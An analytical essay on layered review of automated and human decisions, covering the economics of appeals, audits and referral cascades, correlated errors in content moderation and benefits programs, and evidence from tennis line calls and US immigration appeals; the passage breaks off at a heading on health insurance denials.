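# Layered review of AI decisions: correcting errors when appeal capacity is limited and errors are correlated

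## What is layered review, and when are errors correlated?

In layered review, one decision-maker settles every case and a second, slower and more expensive one reviews some of them. Courts are the familiar example. Trial courts find the facts and decide, appellate courts reconsider part of what the trial courts decided, and a supreme court hears very few cases. *The Judicial Hierarchy* (Kastellec, 2017) surveys the research on why courts are organized this way. One school, the "team" approach, assumes that all the judges want the same correct outcomes and lack only time and information. On that view, the hierarchy is a way to get as many cases right as possible with limited effort.

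Benefit agencies, health insurers and online platforms work similarly, and software now makes or prepares many of their first decisions. The change has gone furthest on platforms. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, states that automated systems decide essentially every eligible item within a given area of moderation unless the law requires a person to decide. Human effort has moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the system decides them.

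The first tier is the person or system that makes the initial decision in every case. The second tier is a slower, more expensive reviewer. Its review capacity, K, is the number of cases it can properly examine in a period. An error is an initial decision that differs from the one the governing rules require when applied correctly to the evidence. A platform that correctly enforces a bad rule therefore makes no error in this sense.

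### How a case reaches the second tier

The most familiar form of review is the appeal, in which the affected person contests the decision. In Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, a pilot called WISeR has required advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states since January 2026. Private companies use AI to help judge the requests. Patients and providers keep their usual right to appeal, and a company forfeits its payment for a denial that an appeal overturns, according to *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Online platforms handle far more appeals. EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million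 content moderation decisions* (2026).

A case can also move up by referral, when the first tier's confidence is low. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the standard design in content moderation, in which software may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and queues less certain cases for human teams. An arrangement like this, in which a cheap first judge passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one, is called a cascade. Its weak point is that it relies on the first tier's confidence to flag possible errors, so a mistake made with high confidence is never referred. Some programs therefore base referral on the outcome rather than on confidence. In WISeR, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, regardless of the software's confidence.

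Finally, an overseer can pick cases without waiting for a complaint or an expression of doubt. US law requires the Social Security Administration to recheck at least half of the disability claims that state agencies allow and, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, to focus on the decisions most likely to be wrong. An audit, in the usual sense, draws its cases at random. SNAP, the US food-assistance program, uses both targeted and random checks. Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that states must draw a random sample of households each month and investigate each one intensively. Many states also use predictive models to choose which cases an experienced colleague should double-check, sometimes before any money goes out.

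Which of these routes is open matters a good deal. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, has received complaints since 2020 from users who lost their accounts, but it has no authority under its charter to hear them as appeals. It first ruled on a permanent account ban in June 2026, and only because Meta referred the case (Oversight Board, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026).

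### What a limited second tier can correct

Suppose that a first tier makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5,000 of them wrong. The second tier can examine 4,000 cases, so K = 4,000. When it examines a wrong decision, it puts the decision right nine times in ten; this is the correction rate, s = 0.9. One more quantity is needed, the hit rate π, which is the share of reviewed cases in which the first decision was wrong. Then:

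errors corrected = K × π × s

If the overseer picks cases at random, π equals the first tier's overall error rate of 5%. The 4,000 reviewed cases then include 200 wrong decisions, and reviewers correct 180 of them. If the cases come from appeals, and 40% of the appealed decisions are wrong, the same staff correct 1,440. If every reviewed case were an error, they would correct 3,600. Even then, 1,400 errors would remain, 1,000 because nobody had time to review them and 400 because reviewers missed them.

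A second tier also makes mistakes of its own. The wrongful reversal rate, r, is the chance that it overturns a decision that was right, and subtracting those reversals gives the net gain:

net gain = K[πs − (1 − π)r]

With r = 2% the three cases come out as follows.

| How cases are chosen | Hit rate (π) | Errors corrected | Wrongful reversals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 180 | 76 | 104 |
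| By appeal | 40% | 1,440 | 48 | 1,392 |
| Perfect targeting | 100% | 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 |

Random review loses more than 40% of its benefit, because 3,800 of its 4,000 cases were right to begin with and each one is an opportunity to spoil a good decision. The net gain reaches zero when π = r/(r + s), here about 2.2%. A first tier with an error rate of 2% would come out slightly worse from random review by this second tier, if the reviewer's verdict always replaced the original. (Random review can still be worth having as a measurement.)

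Low hit rates of this kind occur in practice. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* projects that 5,707 of the 354,496 disability allowances the agency rechecked in fiscal year 2024, or 1.6%, will change to denials. It estimates that 3,143 of those denials will remain after applicants have appealed, which means appeals will undo about 45% of the reversals. Some of the undone reversals may not be reviewers' mistakes, since applicants can bring new evidence. But if all of them were, r would be only about 0.7%, and the reviews would still have produced roughly four wrongful reversals for every five lasting corrections, because nearly all the allowances reviewed were correct.

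The agency still considers the program good value, with an estimated $919 million in lifetime savings against $74 million in costs. The two assessments differ because the formula weights all errors equally, while the agency counts dollars. Anyone who thinks that refusing a disabled person is worse than paying someone ineligible would weight the errors differently from both.

The correction rate of 0.9 is also somewhat generous. In his simulation of food-benefit reviews, Chohlas-Wood assumes that a ten-minute check of one part of a case, such as earned income, has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. He raises this to 80% for a real error that an AI tool has already flagged for the reviewer. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they are a reminder that a review can be just a quick check.

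Later sections change one term at a time. Who chooses to appeal determines π, and a backlog reduces K. A reviewer prone to the same mistakes as the first tier has a lower s. When a mistake repeats, correcting it once can be worth far more than one case.

### Repeated errors and shared errors

So far we have assumed that each of the 5,000 errors occurs independently, and so does each miss by the second tier. Both assumptions can fail. People call either failure "correlated errors", which causes confusion because the remedies differ.

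A repeated error is a mistake that recurs across many cases because of a common cause, such as a faulty rule or model. These errors are correlated between cases, so finding one gives a reviewer good reason to suspect similar cases. A shared error is a mistake that both the first and second tiers of review make in the same case. A second review adds little when errors are correlated between tiers in this way.

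A cartoon from Colombia is a nearly pure example of one error repeated many times. A Facebook user posted it in September 2020; it resembled the national police crest and showed officers beating someone on the ground. Meta wrongly added the image to a bank of forbidden pictures, and software that matches new and old posts against the bank then removed copies en masse, including this user's post, sixteen months after it was posted. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, so the second tier of review recognized the mistake about 210 times. Yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board, because nothing connected the successful appeals to the entry that had caused the removals. The Board recommended that Meta re-examine a banked image when removals based on it are frequently reversed.

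Shared errors are harder to illustrate because they leave few traces. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform's appeal reviewers use the same policy, training and tooling as the system they check. If the software, the reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule the same way, fewer appeals succeed and the audit shows high accuracy, so neither of the usual warning signs reveals the error. Agarwal and colleagues present no data on how often this happens. They also note that reviewers sometimes grant appeals they should refuse, which has the opposite effect, and they leave open which effect is larger.

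The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies in the EU reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Agarwal and colleagues read this as evidence of decisions that platforms wrongly upheld. It is weak evidence of how common shared errors are, because few people take a dispute this far, and those who do are self-selected.

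The two kinds of correlation can occur together or separately. If Meta's appeal reviewers had also believed that the cartoon broke the rules, the error would have been both repeated and shared, and all 215 appeals would have failed. If software and a reviewer both misjudge a single ambiguous photograph, the error is shared but not repeated.

### Why automated first tiers repeat their mistakes

When one model replaces a hundred caseworkers, any error in how it treats a feature of a case is repeated in every case with that feature until somebody changes the model. Human offices can repeat errors too, since a wrong line in a training manual will mislead everyone who reads it. But caseworkers also make errors because of their own misunderstandings, bad days and odd habits, and those errors differ from one caseworker to the next.

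Some systems repeat decisions by design. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that the company's software acts on a new post if it matches, or nearly matches, one already found to break the rules, and that it can do so millions of times. This is useful against a viral hoax, but it also spread a single bad human judgment about a cartoon across the platform. Benefit agencies have the same problem. The official list of cause codes for food-benefit errors includes computer programming errors and faulty "mass changes", in which a computer updates many cases at once.

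A low average error rate does not protect against this. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (November 2026) relayed accounts that Meta employees had given to The Guardian. They said that the AI now replacing human moderators works so much faster than a person that each failure reaches more users. Meta answered that its newest systems make on average 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. Both statements can be true, because an average error rate does not measure how errors cluster. In 100,000 decisions, 5,000 unrelated errors give the same 5% error rate as one broken rule that misfires 5,000 times.

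Studies of review often leave out the clustering of errors. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, for example, the AI tool detects each error independently of the others. A real tool that misreads one of an employer's pay stubs would probably misread the rest, so the agency would miss a whole group of errors at once.

### Why denials come back and approvals do not

Some errors are more likely than others to reach the second tier, and the largest difference is between wrongful refusals and wrongful grants. A person whom an agency wrongly refuses usually learns of the decision, knows facts about the case that the agency overlooked, and stands to gain from a correction. A person who wrongly receives a benefit has good reason not to report the mistake. The economist Canice Prendergast built a theory of public agencies on this observation. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005)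 illustrates his argument with a guilty suspect, who does not report the officer who failed to arrest him, and an unqualified immigrant, who does not point out that the border agency let him in by mistake.

Courts largely avoid this problem because a lawsuit has two sides, so whichever way the judge errs, the losing side can appeal. In a benefits office, the only party is the applicant, who has no reason to appeal a wrongful approval. In the running example, if half of the 5,000 errors were wrongful approvals, appeals could reach at most the other 2,500, however large K is.

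The imbalance can also affect the first tier's behavior. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows that officials who can be hurt by complaints have an incentive to give people what they ask for, even when they should not. Agencies may respond by ignoring some legitimate complaints and tilting oversight against the applicant. People who benefit from an error stay silent whether an official or an automated system made it. But software has no incentive of its own to avoid complaints, so a similar drift would appear only if its developers tuned it to keep appeals or reversals low.

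In content moderation, a harmful post that stays up is the equivalent of a wrongful approval. Its author will not object, but other people can report it, which partly substitutes for the missing appeal. Reporting can be a poor substitute, as in the account ban that the Oversight Board examined, where two posts had shown a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta reviewed them only after she complained to employees she happened to know, and the first of two internal reviews removed a different post and left both threats up.

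Where nobody will complain about an error, an overseer has to select cases for review. The Social Security rechecks serve this purpose, since they cover allowances. WISeR instead requires a clinician to confirm each refusal and has no such rule for approvals. That suits a program in which the companies earn a share of what Medicare does not spend and might therefore refuse too much. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that early in 2026 CMS questioned one contractor, Virtix Health, about its patterns of denials after several providers had complained. However, the financial penalty for a wrong refusal depends largely on someone contesting it. If the clinician confirms the mistake and neither the patient nor the doctor pursues it, the company keeps its payment unless a CMS audit finds the case.

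## How does a right of appeal reduce errors?

In the running example, 40% of appealed decisions were wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions. If people appealed at random, the two figures would be the same, and an appeal system would correct no more errors than a random audit of the same size. Economists who study courts have tried to explain why people with valid grounds are more likely to appeal. They have also studied how first-tier judges behave when they know that someone may appeal, and those results are less reassuring. Their models and experiments concern human judges, and some of the assumptions fit software badly.

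### Letting the losing party choose

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gave the standard account. The person who lost often knows something about whether the decision was wrong. For example, an applicant refused benefits for earning too much knows what she earns. The benefits office cannot get this information just by asking, because everyone who lost would say the decision was wrong. Requiring money or effort to appeal helps solve this problem, because appealing is more worthwhile for people with a good case.

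Suppose that winning an appeal is worth G to the applicant and that appealing costs her c in time, paperwork and perhaps legal help. If the first decision was wrong, the second tier reverses it with probability s, the correction rate, so an appeal is worth sG to her on average. If the decision was right, the second tier reverses it only with probability r, the wrongful reversal rate, and an appeal is worth rG. She appeals when the expected gain exceeds the cost. People with a good case therefore appeal, and people without one do not, whenever

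rG < c < sG

The cost may not fall in this range by itself. An overseer can then charge a fee f, or pay a subsidy (a negative f), so that

rG < c + f < sG

Some value of f always works if the second tier reverses wrong decisions more often than right ones (s > r).

In the running example, the second tier has s = 0.9 and r = 0.02, so for a $5,000 benefit, an appeal is worth $4,500 to someone the office wrongly refused and $100 to someone it rightly refused. If an appeal costs $500, only the wrongly refused person appeals. If it took only $20 worth of effort, both would appeal, and adding a $200 fee would deter only the rightly refused person. If it required a $6,000 lawyer, neither would appeal, and a $3,000 subsidy would bring back only the wrongly refused person.

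Appeals are worthwhile if y < sh, where y is the full cost of an appeal to everyone involved, s is the probability that the second tier corrects an error, and h is the harm from an uncorrected error. Without appeals, each error costs h. With them, it costs y + (1 − s)h, because the second tier still misses some errors. If h = $5,000, y = $1,000 and s = 0.9, the right to appeal cuts the cost of an error from $5,000 to $1,500.

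The alternative to appeals is to spend the money on better first decisions. Shavell prefers appeals because a better first tier costs more in every case, while appeals cost money only in the cases that people contest. Suppose that 30,000 of the 100,000 decisions are refusals, that all 5,000 errors are among them, and that the second tier can hear everyone who appeals. If only the 5,000 wronged applicants appeal, the hearings cost $5 million and correct 4,500 errors. Spread over all the first decisions, the same money would buy $50 of a caseworker's time per case. To prevent as many errors, that extra time would have to cut the error rate from 5% to 0.5%, which is a lot to expect.

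A more accurate first tier may not be much to expect when that tier is software. Fixing a faulty rule or retraining a model costs about the same whether the system then decides a thousand cases or a hundred million, so the cost per case falls as volume grows. The argument for relying on appeals instead of improving the first tier is therefore weakest for the largest automated systems, at least for errors that the developers know how to find and fix.

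It also follows that a first tier should be less accurate when its decisions can be appealed than when they can't. In the example, an extra $50 per decision is worth spending without appeals if it prevents more than 1 error per 100 decisions. With appeals, each error costs only $1,500, so the same spending has to prevent more than 3.3 errors per 100. This reasoning is sound if everyone with a case appeals. If few of them do, an operator who spends less on accuracy because "people can always appeal" is mostly moving the cost onto those who don't.

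### What the losing party has to know

A single fee cannot suit everyone, because the amount at stake varies. With c = $500, the inequality holds only for people with between about $556 and $25,000 to gain. Below that range, people with a good case don't appeal, and above it, even people with a 2% chance of winning do. Hylton and Kim (2026), in *The Economics of Appeals*, add that the stakes differ by side. In their model of civil trials, plaintiffs are reluctant to appeal and defendants are biased towards appealing, because the trial judgment gives the two sides different things to lose.

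Applicants' not knowing whether they were wrongly refused does more damage than unequal stakes. Suppose the 30,000 refused applicants receive a notice with no reasons and none of them can tell whether the refusal was a mistake, so each can only go by the average chance of success. If everyone appealed, the second tier would reverse 4,500 of the 5,000 wrong refusals and 500 of the 25,000 right ones. Each applicant therefore sees a one in six chance, which makes an appeal worth about $833. If appealing costs $500, all 30,000 appeal, and the hit rate is 17%. If it costs more than $833, nobody appeals. No fee or subsidy can separate the wrongly refused from the rightly refused, because both groups see the same odds.

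How closely automated decisions resemble this case depends on the kind of decision. If the rule is simple, such as an income limit, an applicant can check the result against what she knows about herself, even if the notice is poor. But when the decision rests on a risk score built from many factors, she may have nothing to check it against, because her own records don't show what the score should have been. Useful reasons in a refusal letter therefore help correct errors, because they make an appeal look more promising to people who were wronged, relative to everyone else.

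The cost of appealing, c, can also be too low to discourage weak appeals. When an appeal takes only a few clicks, c is close to zero, and anyone with even a small chance of success has reason to try. A fee would fix this in theory, but it would also shut out people who cannot pay it up front, whatever their chances. Shavell's inequality leaves out this problem because it assumes that anyone whose expected gain from an appeal exceeds its cost can afford to pay.

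### What a reviewer may infer from an appeal

If only wronged people appeal, a reviewer who understands this can reverse every decision that reaches her without reading the file. Edward Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, argued that this destroys the model. Once reviewers reverse everything, everyone who lost will appeal because they are sure to win. In the example, the second tier would go from 5,000 good appeals to 30,000 mostly bad ones. A reviewer who noticed would stop reversing automatically, and the bad appeals would then stop too. Schwartz doubted that this process would ever reach a stable point. He thought the model kept good appeals separate from bad ones only because Shavell's judges behave like automatons.

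Shavell had anticipated the point and proposed procedural rules barring reviewers from drawing the inference. Schwartz rejected this solution because such rules are not "subgame perfect", a game theory term that here means a rational reviewer with an appeal in front of her would have reason to break them.

Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) defends the assumption that appeals judges base their decisions only on what happened at trial. Teachers of civil procedure whom he consulted agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps itself grounds for reversal, for a judge to cite the fact that an appeal was brought as a reason for her judgment. Courts also restrict themselves largely to the trial record.

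Shavell seems right about courts as institutions, though a judge can make an inference without citing it. The rule is harder to apply when the second tier is software. Developers can easily withhold the label "appealed" from a model, but if they train it on past appeals and 40% of those succeeded, the model will tend to learn a high starting probability of error from the cases. Schwartz's inference will then be built into the model without anybody intending it.

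### Hierarchies with no final errors

Charles Cameron and Lewis Kornhauser found that appeals can still separate wrong decisions from right ones when reviewers draw inferences from the fact that someone appealed. *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2005) summarizes this result from a companion paper and extends it. In their model, a reviewer examines each appeal and establishes the truth with probability q. If she succeeds, she rules accordingly. If she can't establish the truth, she reverses the decision because she infers that only people with a valid case would have appealed.

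Consider someone who rightly lost. He wins on appeal only if the truth fails to come out, which makes an appeal worth (1 − q)G to him. He stays away if that is less than the cost, or

q > 1 − c/G

When this holds, everyone who appeals has valid grounds, so the reviewer is right to reverse when in doubt, and no errors remain at the end. In the earlier inequality, s has become 1 and r has become 1 − q. The process remains stable because reviewers still check the evidence often enough that a groundless appeal leaves the appellant worse off on average.

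The condition is harder to meet when the benefit is larger. If an appeal costs $500, the reviewer has to establish the truth more than 90% of the time for a $5,000 benefit and more than 99% of the time for a $50,000 benefit. Below the threshold, some people without a case also appeal, and the reviewer can no longer reverse every unclear case. Suppose she establishes the truth 80% of the time and the benefit is $5,000. In equilibrium she reverses half of the unclear cases, so the expected gain from appealing without a case equals the $500 cost. Equal numbers of people then appeal with and without a case, and 10% of each group get the wrong result.

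A third tier relaxes the condition. Suppose a party that rightly lost persuades the middle court to reverse. The opponent, who has now wrongly lost, will appeal to the top court, which will probably correct the error. The first party foresees this and doesn't appeal in the first place. The top court therefore receives no cases, so it could spend enough time on any that arrived to meet the accuracy threshold. In this version of the model, there is no limit on how inaccurate the lower courts can be. But the argument requires an opponent with a reason to contest a wrongful reversal, and a benefits applicant has no such opponent.

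The companion paper also assumes that by the end of the trial both parties know who should have won. In *Decision Rules*, Cameron and Kornhauser drop this assumption and suppose that only the defendant is sure to know. Errors can still fall to zero, but only if the lower court rules against the party who knows the truth when the evidence is unclear, even if it thinks that party is probably in the right. A defendant who should have won will then appeal, and one who should have lost will not, so her choice reveals what she knows. If the court had ruled for her, she would not have appealed in either case.

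An automated benefits system could adopt this rule by refusing every unclear claim and waiting for appeals. In the model, if 8,000 of 10,000 unclear claims are valid, all 8,000 valid claimants appeal and win, the other 2,000 give up, and no final errors remain after 8,000 hearings. But if only half of the valid claimants appeal, the system wrongly refuses 4,000 people. Approving all 10,000 claims would produce 2,000 errors and require no hearings.

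The zero-error result is useful mostly because it shows which conditions must hold. Someone must know the right answer, be able to prove it to a careful reviewer, and appeal whenever an appeal is in their interest. Judges at every level must want the same thing, which rules out a first tier that saves money by refusing claims. The model also counts errors only in the final outcome, so an eight-month wait for food benefits does not count as an error if the family eventually gets them. Cameron and Kornhauser present the model as an analysis of courts, where these conditions are more plausible, and they suggest that improving what the parties learn at trial may be highly desirable.

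### How the threat of appeal changes first decisions

So far, we have assumed that the first tier makes the same errors regardless of what happens afterwards. But a judge who dislikes being overruled may decide differently because someone can appeal. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models this effect, and in the model the appeals court has to do very little.

Suppose the correct award in a lawsuit is $10,000 and an appeal costs either side $1,000. The judge sympathizes with the plaintiff and would like to award $15,000, but the defendant would then appeal and get the award cut to $10,000. Neither side gains by appealing an award between $9,000 and $11,000, so the judge chooses $11,000, the closest in that range to what he wanted. The threat of appeal removes four-fifths of his bias even though nobody appeals. Cheaper appeals would narrow the range, and a full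 subsidy would shrink it to the correct award.

Shavell compares appeals with random monitoring, which is close to an audit. An overseer who audits decisions does not know in advance which ones are bad, so she must keep paying to check some fraction of them even when the judge behaves perfectly. The parties already know which decisions are bad, so he calls an appeals process "monitoring from below by an informed party". Audits can still work better, because a heavy enough penalty leads the judge to choose exactly the correct award, whereas costly appeals let him deviate from it somewhat.

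The result that nobody appeals no longer holds if the judge is unsure what an appeal would cost the parties. He then makes some decisions that risk an appeal, some people do appeal, and the hearings may cost more than the better decisions are worth. The threat of appeal is also weaker when the court can refuse to hear appeals. Shavell (2010) later examined this kind of discretionary review separately. If only one side can appeal, as in a Social Security claim, the threat discourages errors only in decisions that go against that side.

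The last condition is that the trial judge and the appeals judge must have different preferences. Shavell notes that if their preferences are the same, the appeals process is worthless, because the appeals judge would uphold whatever the trial judge did. Appeals are also worthless for correcting a misunderstanding that both judges share.

There is some evidence that judges respond to the chance of an appeal. Berlemann and Christmann (2016), in *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?*, used case records from a German trial court. They found that easily observed features of a case predicted whether someone would appeal, and that judges put in less effort when an appeal was unlikely, after allowing for the case's complexity. This fits the idea that the threat of appeal keeps judges careful. It also means that cases that are unlikely to be appealed get less careful first decisions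 as well as less review.

### When review weakens the first tier

A judge might also make less effort because she expects someone else to catch her mistakes. *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) models both this motive and the fear of reversal. The judge in the model cares about wrong outcomes and her reputation, and chooses how much effort to make.

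Say an uncorrected error bothers her as much as losing 100 units of something she values, and a reversal costs her z units. Without appeals, each mistake costs her 100. With appeals that catch 90% of mistakes, it costs her 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × z. If z is 20, this comes to 28, and she has much less reason to be careful than before. If z is 150, it comes to 145, and she has more. In general a right of appeal strengthens this incentive only if being reversed hurts her more than being wrong does. A conscientious judge with little concern for her reputation is the one who eases off. (The full model also allows for effects on crime, since accurate courts deter offenders, and this makes the overall result less clear-cut.)

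A less careful first tier does not necessarily lead to more errors after appeals. Suppose the second tier corrects 90% of the errors appealed to it. If every wronged person appeals, the first tier's error rate would have to rise from 5% to over 50% before the appeal system did more harm than good. If only one in five appeals, the second tier corrects just 18% of all errors, and a rise from 5% to 6.1% cancels the benefit. Carelessness in the first tier therefore matters most where few people appeal, and it is also hardest to notice there.

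Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, traced the result to an assumption that the appeals court is equally accurate regardless of the trial judge's effort. This assumption is often wrong, because appeals courts in common-law countries rely on the facts that the trial court gathered, so a careful trial judge also makes the appeal more accurate. In their model, if a judge's effort improves the appeals court's accuracy at least as much as her own, appeals lead her to work harder whatever her motives. If her effort improves the appeals court's accuracy less than her own, she works harder only when her concern for her reputation sufficiently outweighs her concern about the outcome. The danger that judges will relax is therefore greater where the second tier starts afresh, as appeals courts in civil-law countries often do.

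Feess and Sarel (2018) later tested the model in a laboratory in *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System*. They report that participants put in more effort when a reversal carried a reputational loss and when effort made the appeals court more accurate. Participants who cared more about others also tried harder. Laboratory participants are not judges, but real courts offer no comparison group without appeals, and nobody can observe a judge's effort directly.

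A second-tier reviewer who starts afresh is less likely to carry over the first tier's mistakes, but she also gives the first tier less reason to prepare the case well.

Appeals can also bias decisions. In a model by the political scientist Ryan Hübert, trial judges who dislike reversal enough lean towards the richer party, which can better afford to appeal. In Shavell's example, if an appeal still costs the defendant $1,000 but costs the plaintiff $4,000, the safe range runs from $6,000 to $11,000, so a judge can underpay the plaintiff by $4,000 but overpay her by only $1,000. Hübert also finds that appeals driven by the parties allow unbiased judges to put less effort into getting cases right. *Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems* (Friehe and Wohlschlegel, 2019) presents a model in which the possibility of appeal makes the stronger side more likely to win, because that side has more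 reason to invest in the first round.

### Line calls in professional tennis

Tennis is a rare setting where first decisions can be observed with and without review, and where we know which of them were wrong. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have it settled by Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of about 3.6 mm. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed even before players could challenge calls. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to compare officials' initial calls in 109 men's singles matches without review and 589 with it.

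Officials became more willing to call close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. These figures adjust for ball position, speed, the score and the type of match.

The likely reason is that the two kinds of mistake have different consequences when a challenge succeeds. If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is normally over. If he calls it out and it was in, he has stopped a rally that should have continued, and the umpire must decide, with the crowd watching, whether to award the point or replay it. Officials seem to have started avoiding this second, more awkward mistake. Within matches, they also adjusted their later calls more after a reversed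 "out" call than after a reversed "in" call.

The officials' overall accuracy changed much less. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the initial error rate fell by a statistically significant 1.4 points in the raw comparison. With controls, the fall was 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.8, which is not significant. So there is no sign that officials grew careless because a machine would correct them, and no firm evidence that they became more accurate. The average may hide differences between tasks, since the officials' error rate on serves landing within 20 mm of the line was 7.3 points higher under review.

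The evidence that review changed the mix of errors is stronger than the evidence that it changed their number, but it is not conclusive. The main contrast between balls just outside and just inside the line was 14.5 points (p = 0.034). When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the contrast was 10.2 points, which could have arisen by chance in that smaller sample (p = 0.152). Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and the data don't show how much of the change came from fear of embarrassment and how much from officials learning from the replays.

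The value of the change depends on how much each kind of error matters. Without statistical controls, initial errors fell from 13.9 to 12.5 per 100 close calls, and successful challenges brought the total down to 9.0. If all errors are equally bad and correcting them has no downside, the officials' response made review about a third more valuable than it would have been had their behavior stayed the same. But if wrongly calling a ball in is more than about four times as bad as wrongly calling it out, their response made review less valuable. An estimate of a second tier's benefit based on the first tier's errors before review was introduced could therefore be too high or too low.

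### Does software respond to the threat of appeal?

Software has no stake of its own in avoiding complaints, so the prospect of an appeal or a human check makes it neither more nor less careful. Appeals can affect an automated first tier only through the people who operate the system or the data they train it on.

Operators can respond much like the judges in these models, who put in less effort when reversal is unlikely. The payment rule in Medicare's WISeR pilot gives the companies a direct reason to avoid reversals, but a low appeal rate can make it a weak one. If an overturned denial costs a company $100, one in ten wrongly denied patients appeals, and 90% of those appeals succeed, then a wrong denial costs the company $9 on average. On this incentive alone, a more accurate model is worth buying only if it costs less than $9 for each wrong denial it prevents. Unlike a judge, who decides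 how much effort to put into each case, the company makes this choice once, when it buys the model, and the choice affects every case.

Developers can also use reversals to retrain the system, but it then improves only after people have received wrong decisions, contested them and won. Shavell's threat of appeal, by contrast, may work without any appeals, because a human judge can foresee an appeal and avoid it by deciding correctly.

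What the model learns also depends on who appealed. Suppose the first tier wrongly refuses 100 applicants in each of two groups, and half of them appeal in the first group but only a twentieth in the second. With s = 0.9, the training data will contain about 45 known errors from the first group and 4 or 5 from the second. If the developers treat every other refusal as correct, the retrained model will tend to wrongly refuse fewer people in the first group and hardly change for the second. Hübert's judges favor the party that can afford to appeal because they dislike reversal. A model could develop the same bias because its developers treated unappealed refusals as correct.

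The shift seen in tennis could also happen in software, and faster. Officials' calls appear to have changed gradually over months, but an operator who finds that one kind of error causes expensive reversals can move a decision threshold in an afternoon, which changes the mix of errors across all later cases.

Shavell suggested that something like an appeals process can discipline any agent, inside or outside a court, if a third person can observe what the agent did, can report it credibly, and has a reason to report it. A person refused by an automated system usually has a reason. Whether she can observe enough depends on the information in the notice about the grounds for the refusal. Whether her report is credible depends on whether the reviewer can check it against evidence such as her pay stubs or her doctor's notes, and not only against the system's own record of the case.

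## Which errors are appealed, and which never are?

In US immigration courts, many immigrants who may have a good case never appeal, partly because of the judge who ruled against them. This conflicts with the theory of appeals, which assumes that people with a good case appeal whenever the likely gain exceeds the cost. A person who wrongly loses may be deported, so even an expensive appeal with a modest chance of success should be worth bringing.

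### Harsh judges and missing appeals

In *The failure of immigration appeals*, Hausman (2016) used an internal government database he obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request. According to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows*, he tracked more than 2 million cases between the early 1990s and 2014, excluding people in government custody. He could follow a case from the immigration judge to the Board of Immigration Appeals, the second tier, and on to the federal courts of appeals.

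Within a court, chance largely determines which judge an immigrant gets. If assignment is random, judges who hear enough cases receive about the same mix of strong and weak claims. TRAC, a research group that publishes immigration court data, points out that a large difference between their decisions must then come from something other than the claims, such as the judges' own leanings. Assignment was not perfectly random in practice, and Hausman accounted for this when he compared each judge with the average for the same court.

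Some immigration judges were up to three times as likely as colleagues in the same court to order deportation, and in some courts the choice of judge changed an immigrant's chances by as much as 40 percentage points. On average, the disparities were three times as large as those between federal judges deciding whether to send a convicted criminal to prison. When two judges hear similar cases and one orders far more deportations, at least one of them must often be wrong, unless the law leaves the choice to the judge. Hausman measured consistency and did not try to establish which judge was right.

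Hausman found that neither the Board nor the federal courts reversed the harsh judges more often than other judges. They would have done so if appeals corrected the harsh judges' mistakes.

His explanation is that harsh judges also decide cases quickly. Some judges let cases run up to two years longer, on average, than others in the same court. Lawyers cost thousands of dollars, so an immigrant needs time to save the money or find a cheaper lawyer. Harsh judges more often order deportation before the immigrant has found a lawyer or applied for permission to stay, and immigrants without lawyers almost never appeal.

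This can hide a bad judge. Suppose a harsh judge wrongly orders 200 people deported and a generous judge wrongly orders 50. Forty people in each group have a lawyer, and only they appeal. With a correction rate of 0.9, the Board corrects 36 errors by each judge, leaving 164 by the harsh judge and 14 by the generous one. The difference is still 150, but the harsh judge now has almost twelve times as many errors as the generous one, up from four times as many. Because the Board received the same number of good appeals against both judges, it has no reason to think that one is worse.

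The government can also appeal, but does so less than a tenth as often as immigrants. In those cases the Board reversed generous judges more often than harsh ones, as one would expect if appeals were working. The government has its own lawyers, so it doesn't depend on the judge for time to find one. Immigrants whose judges allowed more time were also more likely to have a lawyer, to appeal and to win. This supports Hausman's explanation over the possibility that the Board favors the government, which would also fit the reversals in government appeals.

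A single automated system does not vary in harshness as a group of judges does, but its designers decide how long applicants have to send evidence. A system that refuses incomplete claims within seconds may cut applicants off as the impatient judges did. Those refusals would look correct to anyone reviewing the file, because it would contain little evidence.

### Health insurance denials

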